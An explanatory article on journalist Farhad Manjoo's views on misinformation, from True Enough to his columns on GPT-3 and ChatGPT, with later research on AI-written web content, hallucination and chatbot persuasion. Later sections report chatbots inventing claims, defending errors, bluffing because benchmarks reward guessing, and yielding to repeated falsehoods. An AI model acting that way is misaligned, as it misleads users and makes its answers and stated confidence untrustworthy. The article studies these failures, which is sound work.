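# Farhad Manjoo on generative AI, search and online information

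## Manjoo's earlier account of why falsehoods spread

Farhad Manjoo (born 1978) is an American journalist who has written about technology and the news media since around 2000. Manjoo, who uses the pronoun "they", wrote for Wired News and then joined the online magazine Salon in 2002. They moved to Slate, another online magazine, in 2008 and to The Wall Street Journal in 2013. In January 2014 they became the technology columnist of The New York Times, and from 2018 to 2023 they wrote for its opinion pages. In 2024 they returned to Slate with an occasional column about things they had read on Reddit.

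Manjoo's Times columns include early pieces on generative AI, software that produces text or pictures on request. A 2020 column was on OpenAI's GPT-3, and a 2022 column was on the same company's ChatGPT. GPT-3 is a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Given the start of a passage, it continues the text piece by piece. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a language model adapted to hold a conversation. Likely words do not always make a true sentence, so a chatbot can produce a false sentence that is as fluent as a true one, such as a reference to a book that nobody wrote. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a made-up statement that a model presents as fact.

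Long before either column, Manjoo published a theory of misinformation that focused on people. In *True Enough: Learning to Live in a Post-Fact Society* (2008), they tried to explain why Americans had begun to disagree about plain facts despite having more information within reach than ever before.

### The argument of *True Enough*

Manjoo's explanation starts with media choice. *…And Nothing But the Truth*, a book excerpt, compares the old American news business to a dinner party. For about forty years, the television networks, the Associated Press and a few large newspapers picked the topics, and the public listened. Cable channels, talk radio and blogs then turned the dinner into a cocktail party, where guests drift toward people they already agree with and a man who insists that NASA never reached the moon can attract a crowd. Manjoo likes the new freedom but worries about what people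 do with it.

In Manjoo's account, people practice selective exposure, which means they seek out information that agrees with what they already believe. Manjoo's first piece of evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Brock and Balloun published in 1967. Manjoo described it to the interviewer Brooke Gladstone in WNYC Studios' *The Convenient Untruths*. College students listened to speeches through static and could press a button to reduce the noise for a moment, so each press showed that a listener wanted to hear what came next. Nonsmokers pressed it repeatedly during speeches about the harm smoking does, while smokers pressed it only during speeches that told them smoking wasn't so bad.

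The design is neat because it records what people do instead of asking them what they prefer. But Feather, in *Cognitive dissonance, sensitivity, and evaluation*, found that smokers were more interested than nonsmokers in information about smoking and lung cancer, and no more inclined to reject the evidence of harm. Manjoo called the static study one of the most clear-cut experiments on selective exposure. That may be true, but the findings across the field are much less clear-cut.

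In the book's other main experiment, from 2006, Shanto Iyengar of Stanford and Richard Morin of The Washington Post tested whether a news outlet's logo changes who wants to read a story. Iyengar and Hahn later published the full analysis in *Red Media, Blue Media*. Each of the 1,023 registered voters in the sample saw four headlines at a time and clicked on the report they would like to read, over six subjects that ranged from the Iraq war to travel. For 772 of the voters, a computer randomly attached the logos of Fox News, CNN, NPR and the BBC to the headlines. The other 251 saw the same headlines without logos, so any difference between the groups had to come from the logos.

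According to Manjoo's excerpt, a Fox logo on stories about Iraq or national politics tripled their appeal to Republicans. Iyengar and Hahn report that the logo also nearly doubled the rate at which Republicans chose travel and sports stories, though it is hard to see what a partisan would gain from choosing Fox for those subjects. Democrats avoided Fox about as strongly as Republicans avoided CNN and NPR, but they had no single favorite source.

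Iyengar and Hahn also concede that earlier tests of selective exposure had given mixed results. They suggest that partisans had nothing partisan to select when every network carried much the same balanced coverage, an explanation that supports Manjoo's argument. However, the experiment measures clicks rather than belief. A Republican can prefer Fox's story about a Caribbean beach without believing anything false, and people at home can also ignore the news altogether.

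People can avoid unwelcome information, but they can also look at the same evidence and see different things. Boing Boing's *True Enough* (2008) summarizes the point by saying that partisans who watch footage of a political debate will each swear that it favored the other side, while viewers with no stake in it see no bias. Manjoo discussed a more extreme case with Gladstone, that of a doomsday group in 1954. When the world did not end on the predicted date, the members decided that their own efforts had prevented the apocalypse.

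In the WNYC Studios interview, Manjoo therefore stressed the risk that Photoshop will lead people to reject real photographs, more than the risk that they will fall for forgeries. Once any photograph could be a fake, Manjoo argued, everyone has "license to dismiss" the real ones they would rather not believe. Manjoo extended the point to documentary evidence of every kind.

The book also claims that people choose experts badly. Few people can check climate science for themselves, so they have to rely on someone who can. Manjoo explained his reasoning in *Farhad Manjoo, "True Enough"*, a discussion of the book that Dyer-Bennet and Rossney (2008) hosted on the WELL, an online community. When three readers there, Harris, MacFarlane and murffy (2008), raised questions about authority, Manjoo answered that specialists now know ever smaller fields and that the growing number of outlets needs more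 pundits, with partisan outlets picking partisan ones. He argued that a white coat or a confident tone is often enough to make a fake expert convincing, and that viewers who can't tell the difference go with the expert who fits their existing beliefs.

Later in the discussion, Manjoo (2008) gave an example from the political left. After George W. Bush won the 2004 election, a mathematician in Utah decided that the Florida returns proved someone had hacked the voting machines. Political scientists who knew Florida's elections could see she was wrong, but her claim spread faster than their answer, and her profession made it more credible. Manjoo had covered the affair for Salon and concluded that Bush won fairly. Angry readers replied that they knew the election was stolen, whatever the evidence. Manjoo wrote that easy publishing demands more skepticism from everyone, but that "we are not,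 as humans, built for skepticism."

The last step is the loss of shared trust, and with it of shared facts. Each camp has its own outlets and authorities, so nobody is left whom both would trust to settle a dispute. Manjoo cites a 2006 Pew survey in which 56 percent of Republicans rated the economy excellent or good, against 23 percent of Democrats. The gap remained between people with similar incomes. In the 1990s, the two parties' views of the economy had risen together. Some of the 2006 gap may reflect party loyalty rather than belief, since calling the economy poor is an easy way to express dislike of a president. Manjoo takes the answers at face value and concludes that Americans had begun to disagree about what was happening as well as what to do.

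### The Swift Boat campaign

Manjoo's main political example of how the steps fit together is the Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, a group of Vietnam veterans. In May 2004 the group held a press conference in Washington to accuse John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, of dishonorable conduct in the war. Reporters from the wire services, the networks and the big papers came, but the group offered no evidence, and the national media almost entirely ignored it for three months.

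Manjoo told the readers Dyer-Bennet and Rossney had gathered that, in the past, this would have been the end of the matter. Instead, the veterans went to hundreds of right-wing talk radio stations, whose listeners were ready to believe the worst of Kerry. Conservative blogs picked up the claims and began treating them as fact, and supporters passed around videos and documents as proof. A few large donors noticed, and in August the group bought a small amount of television time. Cable news featured the ads, and the rest of the press had to follow. The major outlets then checked the accusations and debunked most of them, to little effect. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 68 percent of Republicans who had seen the group's first ad found it believable, and 73 percent of Democrats found it unbelievable.

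The sequence persuasively explains how a claim can get around editors who have turned it down, but it is weaker evidence that the claim changed people's minds. The survey cannot show how many people the ad persuaded, and Manjoo acknowledges that the ad confirmed what Republicans had suspected all along. Their claim that the campaign "derailed" Kerry's candidacy is stronger than these numbers support.

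Readers on the WELL asked what was new, given that people have always believed what they want to believe. Manjoo agreed that they had, but said technology had changed two things: believers could now find one another easily, and they could collect and circulate material that looked like proof. Bob Rossney, who led the discussion, thought this overstated technology's role. In his view, Americans stopped deferring to authority in the 1960s and 1970s because those in authority had abused it, and the new media only sped up the result. Manjoo answered that radio and television had created the mass audience, so it made sense that newer technology would break it up.

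Later evidence gives Rossney some support. *Epistemic Crisis*, an analysis of links and shares among political websites, describes right-wing sites as an insular cluster that mostly link to one another, while sites from the center to the left form one network around traditional outlets such as The New York Times and CNN. Both sides had the same internet, so if the technology were enough to produce closed communities, the left should have formed one too. Manjoo had noticed in 2008 that conservative blogs were more tightly knit, but by attributing this to psychology he already conceded that something besides the number of channels was involved.

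### How many people live on one-sided news

Manjoo made the argument again in November 2016, days before the presidential election, in a Times column called "How the Internet Is Loosening Our Grip on the Truth". Steele (2016) summarized the column in *Recommended Reading* as arguing that online media can supply "facts" for nearly any position, and that Facebook and the wider internet had become an echo chamber where people look for support rather than information. The mechanism is the same as in the book, but Facebook has taken the place of the talk radio that helped the Swift Boat veterans.

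In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) analyzed billions of records of what Americans browsed and watched between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that 17 percent of Americans were segregated by party in their television news, and roughly 4 percent in their online news. Seventeen percent is many people, and they may matter more in politics than their number suggests, but they are a minority. The online share is also small, given that Manjoo's theory had the internet in its title by 2016.

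The result fits the book better than the column. Manjoo always counted cable television among the causes, though they told Gladstone that it drew a very small audience. Television habits also seem harder to change than online ones. Aguiar (2022), reporting for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, described research that found partisan bubbles more persistent on television than online, and an experiment in which researchers paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month. The fact that the researchers had to pay them suggests a strong preference for Fox.

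A different test bears on the claim that Americans no longer share facts at all. Angelucci and Prat (2024), in *Is Journalistic Truth Dead?*, gave people a minute to sort real headlines from plausible ones a journalist had made up. The average person did this very well, Angelucci told The Journalist's Resource, and the two economists think their findings "cast doubt" on the idea that objective truth is dying. The findings count against the broad phrase "post-fact society", but less against Manjoo's examples. Nearly all of those are questions where one party has a strong reason to want a particular answer, such as whether Iraq had banned weapons, and someone who can recognize real headlines can still get them wrong.

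### Two months of print

Manjoo offered few solutions in 2008. They told Gladstone that the internet made it easier than ever to look up the well-documented truth, but that they didn't know how well it would work to suggest that people do so. When she asked how anyone could resist information that feels so good, they said, "Well, I suppose, just say no?"

Ten years later Manjoo tried something like that. In a Times column of March 2018, they wrote that they had turned off news alerts, "unplugged from Twitter and other social networks", and spent nearly two months getting the news mainly from three printed newspapers and The Economist. They still allowed themselves podcasts and email newsletters. According to Newser's *What Happens When You Get Your News Offline for 2 Months*, Manjoo reported that they felt less anxious, had read six books, and understood events at least as well as before.

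They gave a more mixed account in an interview that WNYC Studios broadcast that month. Because they waited for the newspaper, they avoided the false reports from the first hours of the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, including a hoax that tied the gunman to a white supremacist group. For the same reason, they largely missed the gun control campaign that the surviving students ran on social media.

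In Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times tech columnist ‘unplugged’ from the internet. Except he didn’t* (2018), Dan Mitchell then showed that Manjoo had tweeted on all but five days of the experiment, averaging more than fifteen tweets a day in early February. Manjoo replied by email that they had plainly meant giving up Twitter "as a source of news", not giving up tweeting. Mitchell pointed out that Manjoo had also been retweeting and discussing news stories. The Times declined to publish a correction.

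Joshua Benton was milder in Nieman Lab's *The ❤️ of the matter* (2018). He charted Manjoo's tweets and likes and found real cutbacks in the second halves of January and February, but he too thought "unplugged" was inaccurate and that readers deserved a clarification. Manjoo went back on the radio to explain what they had meant by "unplugged" and to admit, as WBEZ's *Did Farhad “Unplug”?* puts it, that old habits die hard.

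The benefits in the column were one person's impressions, and the tweets make it unclear what produced them. Manjoo was franker a year later in WBUR's *A Call For Journalists To Stop Tweeting* (2019), calling their path away from Twitter "difficult and on and off". They had gone from checking it several times a minute to several times a day. They also said they had many times retweeted something that turned out to be not quite true.

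## The 2020 column on GPT-3: text that passes for human

*True Enough* dealt with falsehoods that people made up and passed on. Manjoo's July 2020 Times column, "How Do You Know a Human Wrote This?", was about software that could write. Gulf News reprinted it. OpenAI, then a research lab with few products, had just given a few hundred software developers access to GPT-3, and many were posting the results on Twitter.

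Manjoo was struck by how little instruction GPT-3 needed. Language models often required extra training for each use; an airline's customer-service bot, for example, needed training on flights. GPT-3 could work from a single line, such as "Dear John, I'm leaving you", and continue the letter in prose that Manjoo found "eerily close" to a person's.

Manjoo gave the example of Matt Shumer, the head of OthersideAI, who was building a service that turned a few bullet points into a full, polite email. In another example, the writer Stew Fortier, as a joke, typed in a sentence introducing an interview in which Barack Obama explained why the buffet chain Golden Corral had banned him for life. GPT-3 wrote the interview, in which the fictional Obama admitted to sneaking shrimp and crab onto his plate until he had emptied the buffet.

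Nobody would mistake that for news, but Manjoo worried about what else GPT-3 could produce. He was concerned that if computers could write humanlike text in bulk, people might not be able to tell it from human writing. GPT-3's makers had listed the dangers in their research paper: misinformation, spam, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money), abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays, and invented stories that win a victim's trust.

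GPT-3 was also bad at separating fact from fiction. Janelle Shane, who runs the blog AI Weirdness, gave it three sentences she had written about whales. She told Manjoo she could tell that the text it added was original because it was "pretty much dead wrong". One person's assessment of one prompt is weak evidence of how often GPT-3 made mistakes. But a reader who knew less about whales could have judged the text only by its style, which was already a poor guide. Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun, whose paper the newsletter Humane Ingenuity quoted, had run experiments in which both students and experts failed to tell human writing from the output of GPT-2, an earlier and weaker model.

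### What became of the safeguards

Manjoo credited OpenAI with giving access to only a small number of users, vetting each application they built, and requiring that all text from GPT-3 be labeled as written by a bot. Manjoo wrote that these precautions "may be enough for now".

The limit on users was gone by November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public. Around half of American adults now use chatbots, and 24 percent use them daily, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center analysis by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026).

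Vetting applications does little once the public has a chatbot, because anyone can copy its text into an email or a web page without building an application. OpenAI also has many competitors. To test a detection method, He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, produced 1,172 fake websites with eight models, several from other companies. Their budget was $300, or less than two cents a page at about fifteen pages per site.

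Newspapers rarely disclose their use of AI. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9 percent as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found that 94 percent of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI. OpenAI's 2020 rule would not bind a newspaper that used another company's model, so these publishers may not have broken any promise, but their readers had no way of knowing whether AI had written what they read.

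Manjoo joked in the column that a machine might soon force them into retirement. Russell and colleagues checked 45,000 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and found them 6.4 times more likely than the same papers' news articles to contain AI-generated text.

Labels might not have protected anyone. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article swayed readers' reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. A disclaimer made no difference, but correcting the article's claims afterwards helped.

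### How much of the web is machine-written

A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The measured share is far lower, though it depends heavily on whether researchers count all web pages or only new ones.

The largest count of all pages is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026). They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and ran them through detectors, programs that look for patterns of wording typical of language models. Detectors flag some human text and miss some AI text, so the researchers estimated how often each error occurs. Almost no page from before 2022 contains AI text, so they treated any flag on those pages as a false alarm. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5 percent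 of the old English-only pages and 28.5 percent of those that mixed English with another language. To estimate the misses, they tested text they knew a model had written. In one large English collection of such text, the detector caught 72 percent. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated that about 24 percent of all pages, and 33 percent of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

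Bestvater and colleagues used the same archive and detector but got a much lower figure, flagging 10 percent of 10,000 English pages from July 2026. They did not correct for AI text the detector missed, but this explains only a small part of the gap, because if the detector catches 72 percent of AI text, the true share would be about 14 percent. The rest presumably comes from differences in how the two teams prepared the pages and how strictly they set the detector. Pew Research Center adds that a commercial detector agreed with its results in 96 percent of cases, though much of that agreement would be expected when about nine pages in ten are human. For English pages as a whole, the share is known only to be between a tenth and a third.

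The estimates for new pages are higher and closer together. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues flagged 35 percent, though only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues also estimated about 35 percent for websites that were new in mid-2025, using the Internet Archive and a commercial detector (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026). The marketing agency Graphite, which looked only at articles and listicles, ran 55,400 of them through three detectors and found that the mainly AI-generated share had stayed near half since early 2025, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

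All of these figures depend on detectors recognizing text from new models. He and Govindan judged each website by fifteen of its pages, which cut false alarms to 0.12 percent of human-written sites and misses to about 2 percent. They classed 20.9 percent of the sites archived in the first seven months of 2026 as mostly machine-written. In September 2026, however, they made 67 new sites with the latest version of a commercial website builder, and their free detector missed every one. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5, so the 20.9 percent figure is a minimum. A commercial detector, Pangram, caught all 67, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one.

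He and Govindan did not consider checking the sites by eye, because people are unreliable at recognizing machine text. So Manjoo was right that readers would struggle to tell it from human writing, though good paid software still can in most cases.

### What readers come across

Much of this text is on pages that few people visit. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many others link to them, giving more weight to links from sites that are themselves well linked. In the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the Financial Times, 11.6 percent of pages contained AI text. The share was 27.5 percent in the bottom group, which includes small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, and about 6 percent on American government sites.

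Search engines filter out some of the rest. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and classed 14 percent of the articles as AI-generated. Among articles in the top position, the share was 7 percent. Graphite's detector wrongly flags 4.2 percent of human articles, so the true overall figure may be nearer 10 percent. The agency also sells advice on how to rank in search results, so it has an interest in the subject.

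Bing seems to filter less. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches in 2025, and 44 percent of them returned at least one mostly machine-written site in the top ten results. Those sites ranked almost as high as the others. Chatbots that search the web draw on similar material. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four of them 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detector flagged about 16 percent of the cited sources as machine-written.

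So AI text makes up perhaps a tenth to a sixth of what people are likely to find, well below its share of new pages. None of these studies recorded what people clicked on or read.

### Whether cheaper falsehoods matter

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that even a large increase in machine-written falsehoods would change little. They distinguish supply, meaning how easily people can produce falsehoods, from demand, meaning how much other people want to believe them. Extra supply matters only if some demand is unmet, and they see no sign of that. Falsehoods are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user consumes very few. A small, very active group consumes most of them, and its members differ from other users in their distrust of institutions or strong partisanship, not in their access to falsehoods. AI also doesn't give people more time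 to read.

They make a similar argument about quality. People see far more reliable news than misinformation, so to tip the balance, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news. They limit the argument to rich democracies, where most of the evidence comes from.

Manjoo's own book supports much of this. *True Enough* attributes the Swift Boat campaign's success mainly to a willing audience. In the 2020 column, Manjoo wrote almost entirely about supply. But most of the dangers that GPT-3's makers listed don't depend on anyone wanting to believe a falsehood. Phishing emails work on people who don't want them, and a fraudulent essay succeeds if the teacher can't detect the fraud.

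The objection has held up well so far on elections. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

It is weaker on money, because low costs make it profitable to publish pages that nobody would have paid a person to write. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and held more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited all its articles to a single fictitious author. About 80 percent of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample had a clear financial motive, compared with 60 percent of the others. People who land on such pages are looking for correct answers, so low demand for falsehoods does not protect them.

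How much harm this does depends on how often the pages are wrong, and the evidence on that conflicts. Dolezal and colleagues had 50 people check factual claims from websites in 33 monthly samples, and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month and the rate of false claims. With only 33 months of data, they could easily have missed a modest effect. Russell and colleagues found that newspaper articles flagged as AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely than human-written ones to contain invented claims. Simon, Altay and Mercier largely set aside such accidental errors because they saw no clear way for the errors to spread far.

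Another reply is that AI can tailor a falsehood to each reader. Simon, Altay and Mercier answered in 2023 that reaching people costs more than writing the messages, that targeted political messages have small effects, and that language models have no information about the individual user. The points about reach and user information no longer hold up well, because millions of people now open a chatbot themselves and tell it about their lives. Experiments have also shown that talking to a chatbot can change what people believe, although this doesn't prove that the tailoring persuades them.

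The last reply is that fakes cast doubt on genuine material, which Manjoo worried about with Photoshop in 2008. Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that this happens but think the technology matters less than partisanship. They note that Donald Trump questioned the "Access Hollywood" recording of his own voice years before chatbots.

People do seem to be more suspicious than the evidence warrants. Dolezal and colleagues surveyed 303 American adults about accuracy, and most said they were encountering more false information as AI content spread. The researchers' own fact-checking did not detect such an increase. Warnings may add to the suspicion. In the two experiments with the misleading article, telling people beforehand to be wary of AI lowered their trust in AI-generated information generally but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on them.

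Detectors can also raise doubts about who wrote a text without being able to settle them. Visokay and colleagues recount that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

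## The 2022 column on ChatGPT: invented facts and admitted limits

Manjoo had been talking to ChatGPT for about two weeks when they wrote the Times column *ChatGPT Has a Devastating Sense of Humor* in December 2022. They called the chatbot the first computer they had found fun and interesting to talk to.

Still, Manjoo declined to praise or condemn ChatGPT strongly. They thought its potential for harm and good was "at least for now, quite limited". It could add to confident-sounding misinformation or help students cheat, but OpenAI seemed to be watching for such problems. Manjoo liked ChatGPT's modesty best. It listed the competing views on whether a hot dog is a sandwich, whether a war can be just and whether abortion is murder, and left the choice to the reader. It also repeatedly warned that its answers might be wrong.

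### Lakes, vaccines and a toilet plunger

In a 2022 column on ChatGPT, Manjoo asked it how much water someone would have to drain from the largest of the Great Lakes to bring it down to the volume of the smallest. ChatGPT gave 2,902 cubic miles for Lake Superior and 393 for Lake Ontario, a difference of 2,509 cubic miles. But it replied that nobody could drain that much, because Superior was "already at its minimum volume". When Manjoo asked about pumping out all the water, ChatGPT produced a long paragraph saying that a lake's size, shape and depth determine the least water it can hold.

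ChatGPT had also picked the wrong lake. Ontario is the smallest by surface area, but Erie holds less water, so the true answer is more than 2,509. Manjoo noticed this and let it pass. Readers need no special knowledge to see that a lake has no minimum volume, but they would have to know about Erie, or look it up, to question the choice of Ontario. The mistake about Erie is therefore less absurd and more likely to end up in a school report.

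ChatGPT did much better on vaccines. It told Manjoo that vaccines do not cause autism, and politely repeated this when Manjoo replied that their uncle said otherwise. When Manjoo asked for a poem about vaccines causing autism, it wrote one about vaccines saving lives. But when Manjoo requested advertising copy for a toilet plunger that cures hepatitis C and makes long-distance phone calls, ChatGPT added its own claim that the cure was "clinically proven". Similar copy for a more plausible product, such as a vitamin pill, could mislead buyers.

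### Training by human ratings

Manjoo credited ChatGPT's good behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method starts with a language model that can only continue text. People write sample conversations, and the model trains on them until it answers questions instead of continuing them. It then produces several answers to the same question, and people rank them. Developers use the rankings to train another model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. Finally, the chatbot produces many answers, the rating model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

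The method rewards whatever the raters approve of. Most raters would recognize the autism claim as false, so a chatbot learns to reject it. A rater who didn't know the volume of Lake Erie could give a wrong answer the top rating, especially if it was clear and polite.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Manjoo that a model trained this way "can tell you when it's wrong" and can challenge a false premise. She also said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT partly so that people's feedback could help the company weed out misunderstandings like the one about the lake. This is a good argument for mistakes that many users would notice and report, such as the one about draining the lake, but few would notice the mistake about Erie.

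Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, was less hopeful. Critics of ChatGPT's design argue that it learns which words go together without learning the concepts behind them. Marcus told Manjoo that ChatGPT "still doesn't understand the physical world" and "still hallucinates". Manjoo thought Marcus clearly had a point.

The complaint about the physical world has not held up well. Artificial Analysis, which published *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), now tests how well language models plan and act in the real world, and it is adding harder tasks. The complaint about hallucination has lasted longer. A better grasp of physics would have prevented ChatGPT's draining mistake, but a model can't work out a fact like a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

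### What a disclaimer can do

Manjoo grew tired of the reminders and asked ChatGPT what use it was if they had to double-check everything. It replied that it was not a definitive source and that checking was the user's responsibility, and it apologized. Manjoo found this humility refreshing because people online rarely admit they may be wrong.

If a chatbot gives ten answers and one is false, putting the same warning under all ten doesn't show the reader which one to doubt, so they have to check everything or nothing. And when Manjoo questioned the claim about the lake, ChatGPT defended it at greater length instead of admitting that it might be wrong.

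Lawyers have a professional duty to check what they file, but many have submitted cases that a chatbot invented. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 American court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the attorneys submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations, and the sanctions exceeded $110,000. The tracker cannot count the lawyers who did check, so it doesn't show how often warnings fail.

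*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the answers made them more skeptical. Apologies are highly conversational, so ChatGPT's humility could have increased readers' trust rather than their caution.

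A chatbot would help more by saying "I don't know" to the particular questions it can't answer.

### Why chatbots guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why chatbots so often fail to admit that they don't know something. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

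Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. A model can learn spelling from many examples because it follows patterns, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. To produce only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true ones from false ones. The researchers prove that its rate of false statements will be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements in an even mix of true and false ones.

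Researchers can also estimate how often a model will get facts without a pattern wrong. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things that turn up only once in a sample is a good guide to how much the sample has missed.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but guessing raises scores on the usual tests. Suppose two chatbots take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others. One answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and scores about 70, but also makes about 30 false statements. A developer who wants the highest score will prefer the chatbot that guesses. Of ten popular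 tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A chatbot with a probability *p* of being right then gains, on average, *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points by answering, which is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, so the bluffer drops to 40 and the cautious chatbot keeps its 60. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and the bluffer falls to minus 200.

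Kalai and colleagues also reproduce a chart that complicates Manjoo's praise of human feedback. It shows that GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, but matched less well afterwards. The chart covers only one model and one kind of question, but it suggests that training can make a chatbot sound more modest while making its confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy.

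Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which chooses how to train its models, so blaming the tests is convenient for the company. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

Recent results support that. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a false answer, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, when it fails to answer correctly. *Bigger models are not the way*, a June 2026 blog post on arrowtsx.dev, lists rates of 86 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 28 percent for the Chinese model GLM-5.2. GPT-5.5 also answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, the highest share up to then, according to Live in the Future. That means it gave false answers to about 37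 of every 100 questions and admitted ignorance on about six.

Voss reports that by November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2 percent on a newer version of the test, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 percent of the questions correctly. If the rate is defined the same way, that means no more than two or three false answers per 100 questions. This kind of caution is useful to readers because it applies to specific questions.

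*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test that measured the share of easy questions models answer correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4 percent, so a correct answer once doesn't guarantee a correct answer the next time.

### Whether a chatbot can correct a false belief

The exchange about the uncle suggests a more hopeful use for chatbots, since they can answer the same objection calmly as many times as it is raised. *True Enough* gives reason to doubt that this would help, because the people it describes avoid unwelcome facts and reinterpret the ones they can't avoid.

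A chatbot also has to keep rejecting a false claim when a user repeats it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study that put more pressure on seven language models than Manjoo put on ChatGPT, by repeating the same falsehood throughout a conversation. The models affirmed it in 0.08 to 12.3 percent of their responses, depending on the model, and some switched back and forth.

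The best-known evidence that chatbots can change minds is from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They suspected that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the evidence was too weak or too general. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to their reasons over three rounds of conversation. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the effect persisted two months later, even among people with deeply held beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

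Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the study's public dataset. They posted corrected data in September 2026, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand now count 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The effect is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

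The method also works on a belief that divides the parties. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to a chatbot about their own claim reduced their confidence in it more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong did. The strongest deniers changed the most, though their confidence also had the most room to drop. The participants resemble the angry readers who told Manjoo they knew the 2004 election was stolen.

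Facts seem to matter more than who presents them or whether they are tailored to a person's values. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the AI was human. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between arguments tailored to a person's values and arguments tailored only to the claim.

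*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments with similar results. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Giving the models information about the person added less than half a percentage point to the average change in opinion. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade.

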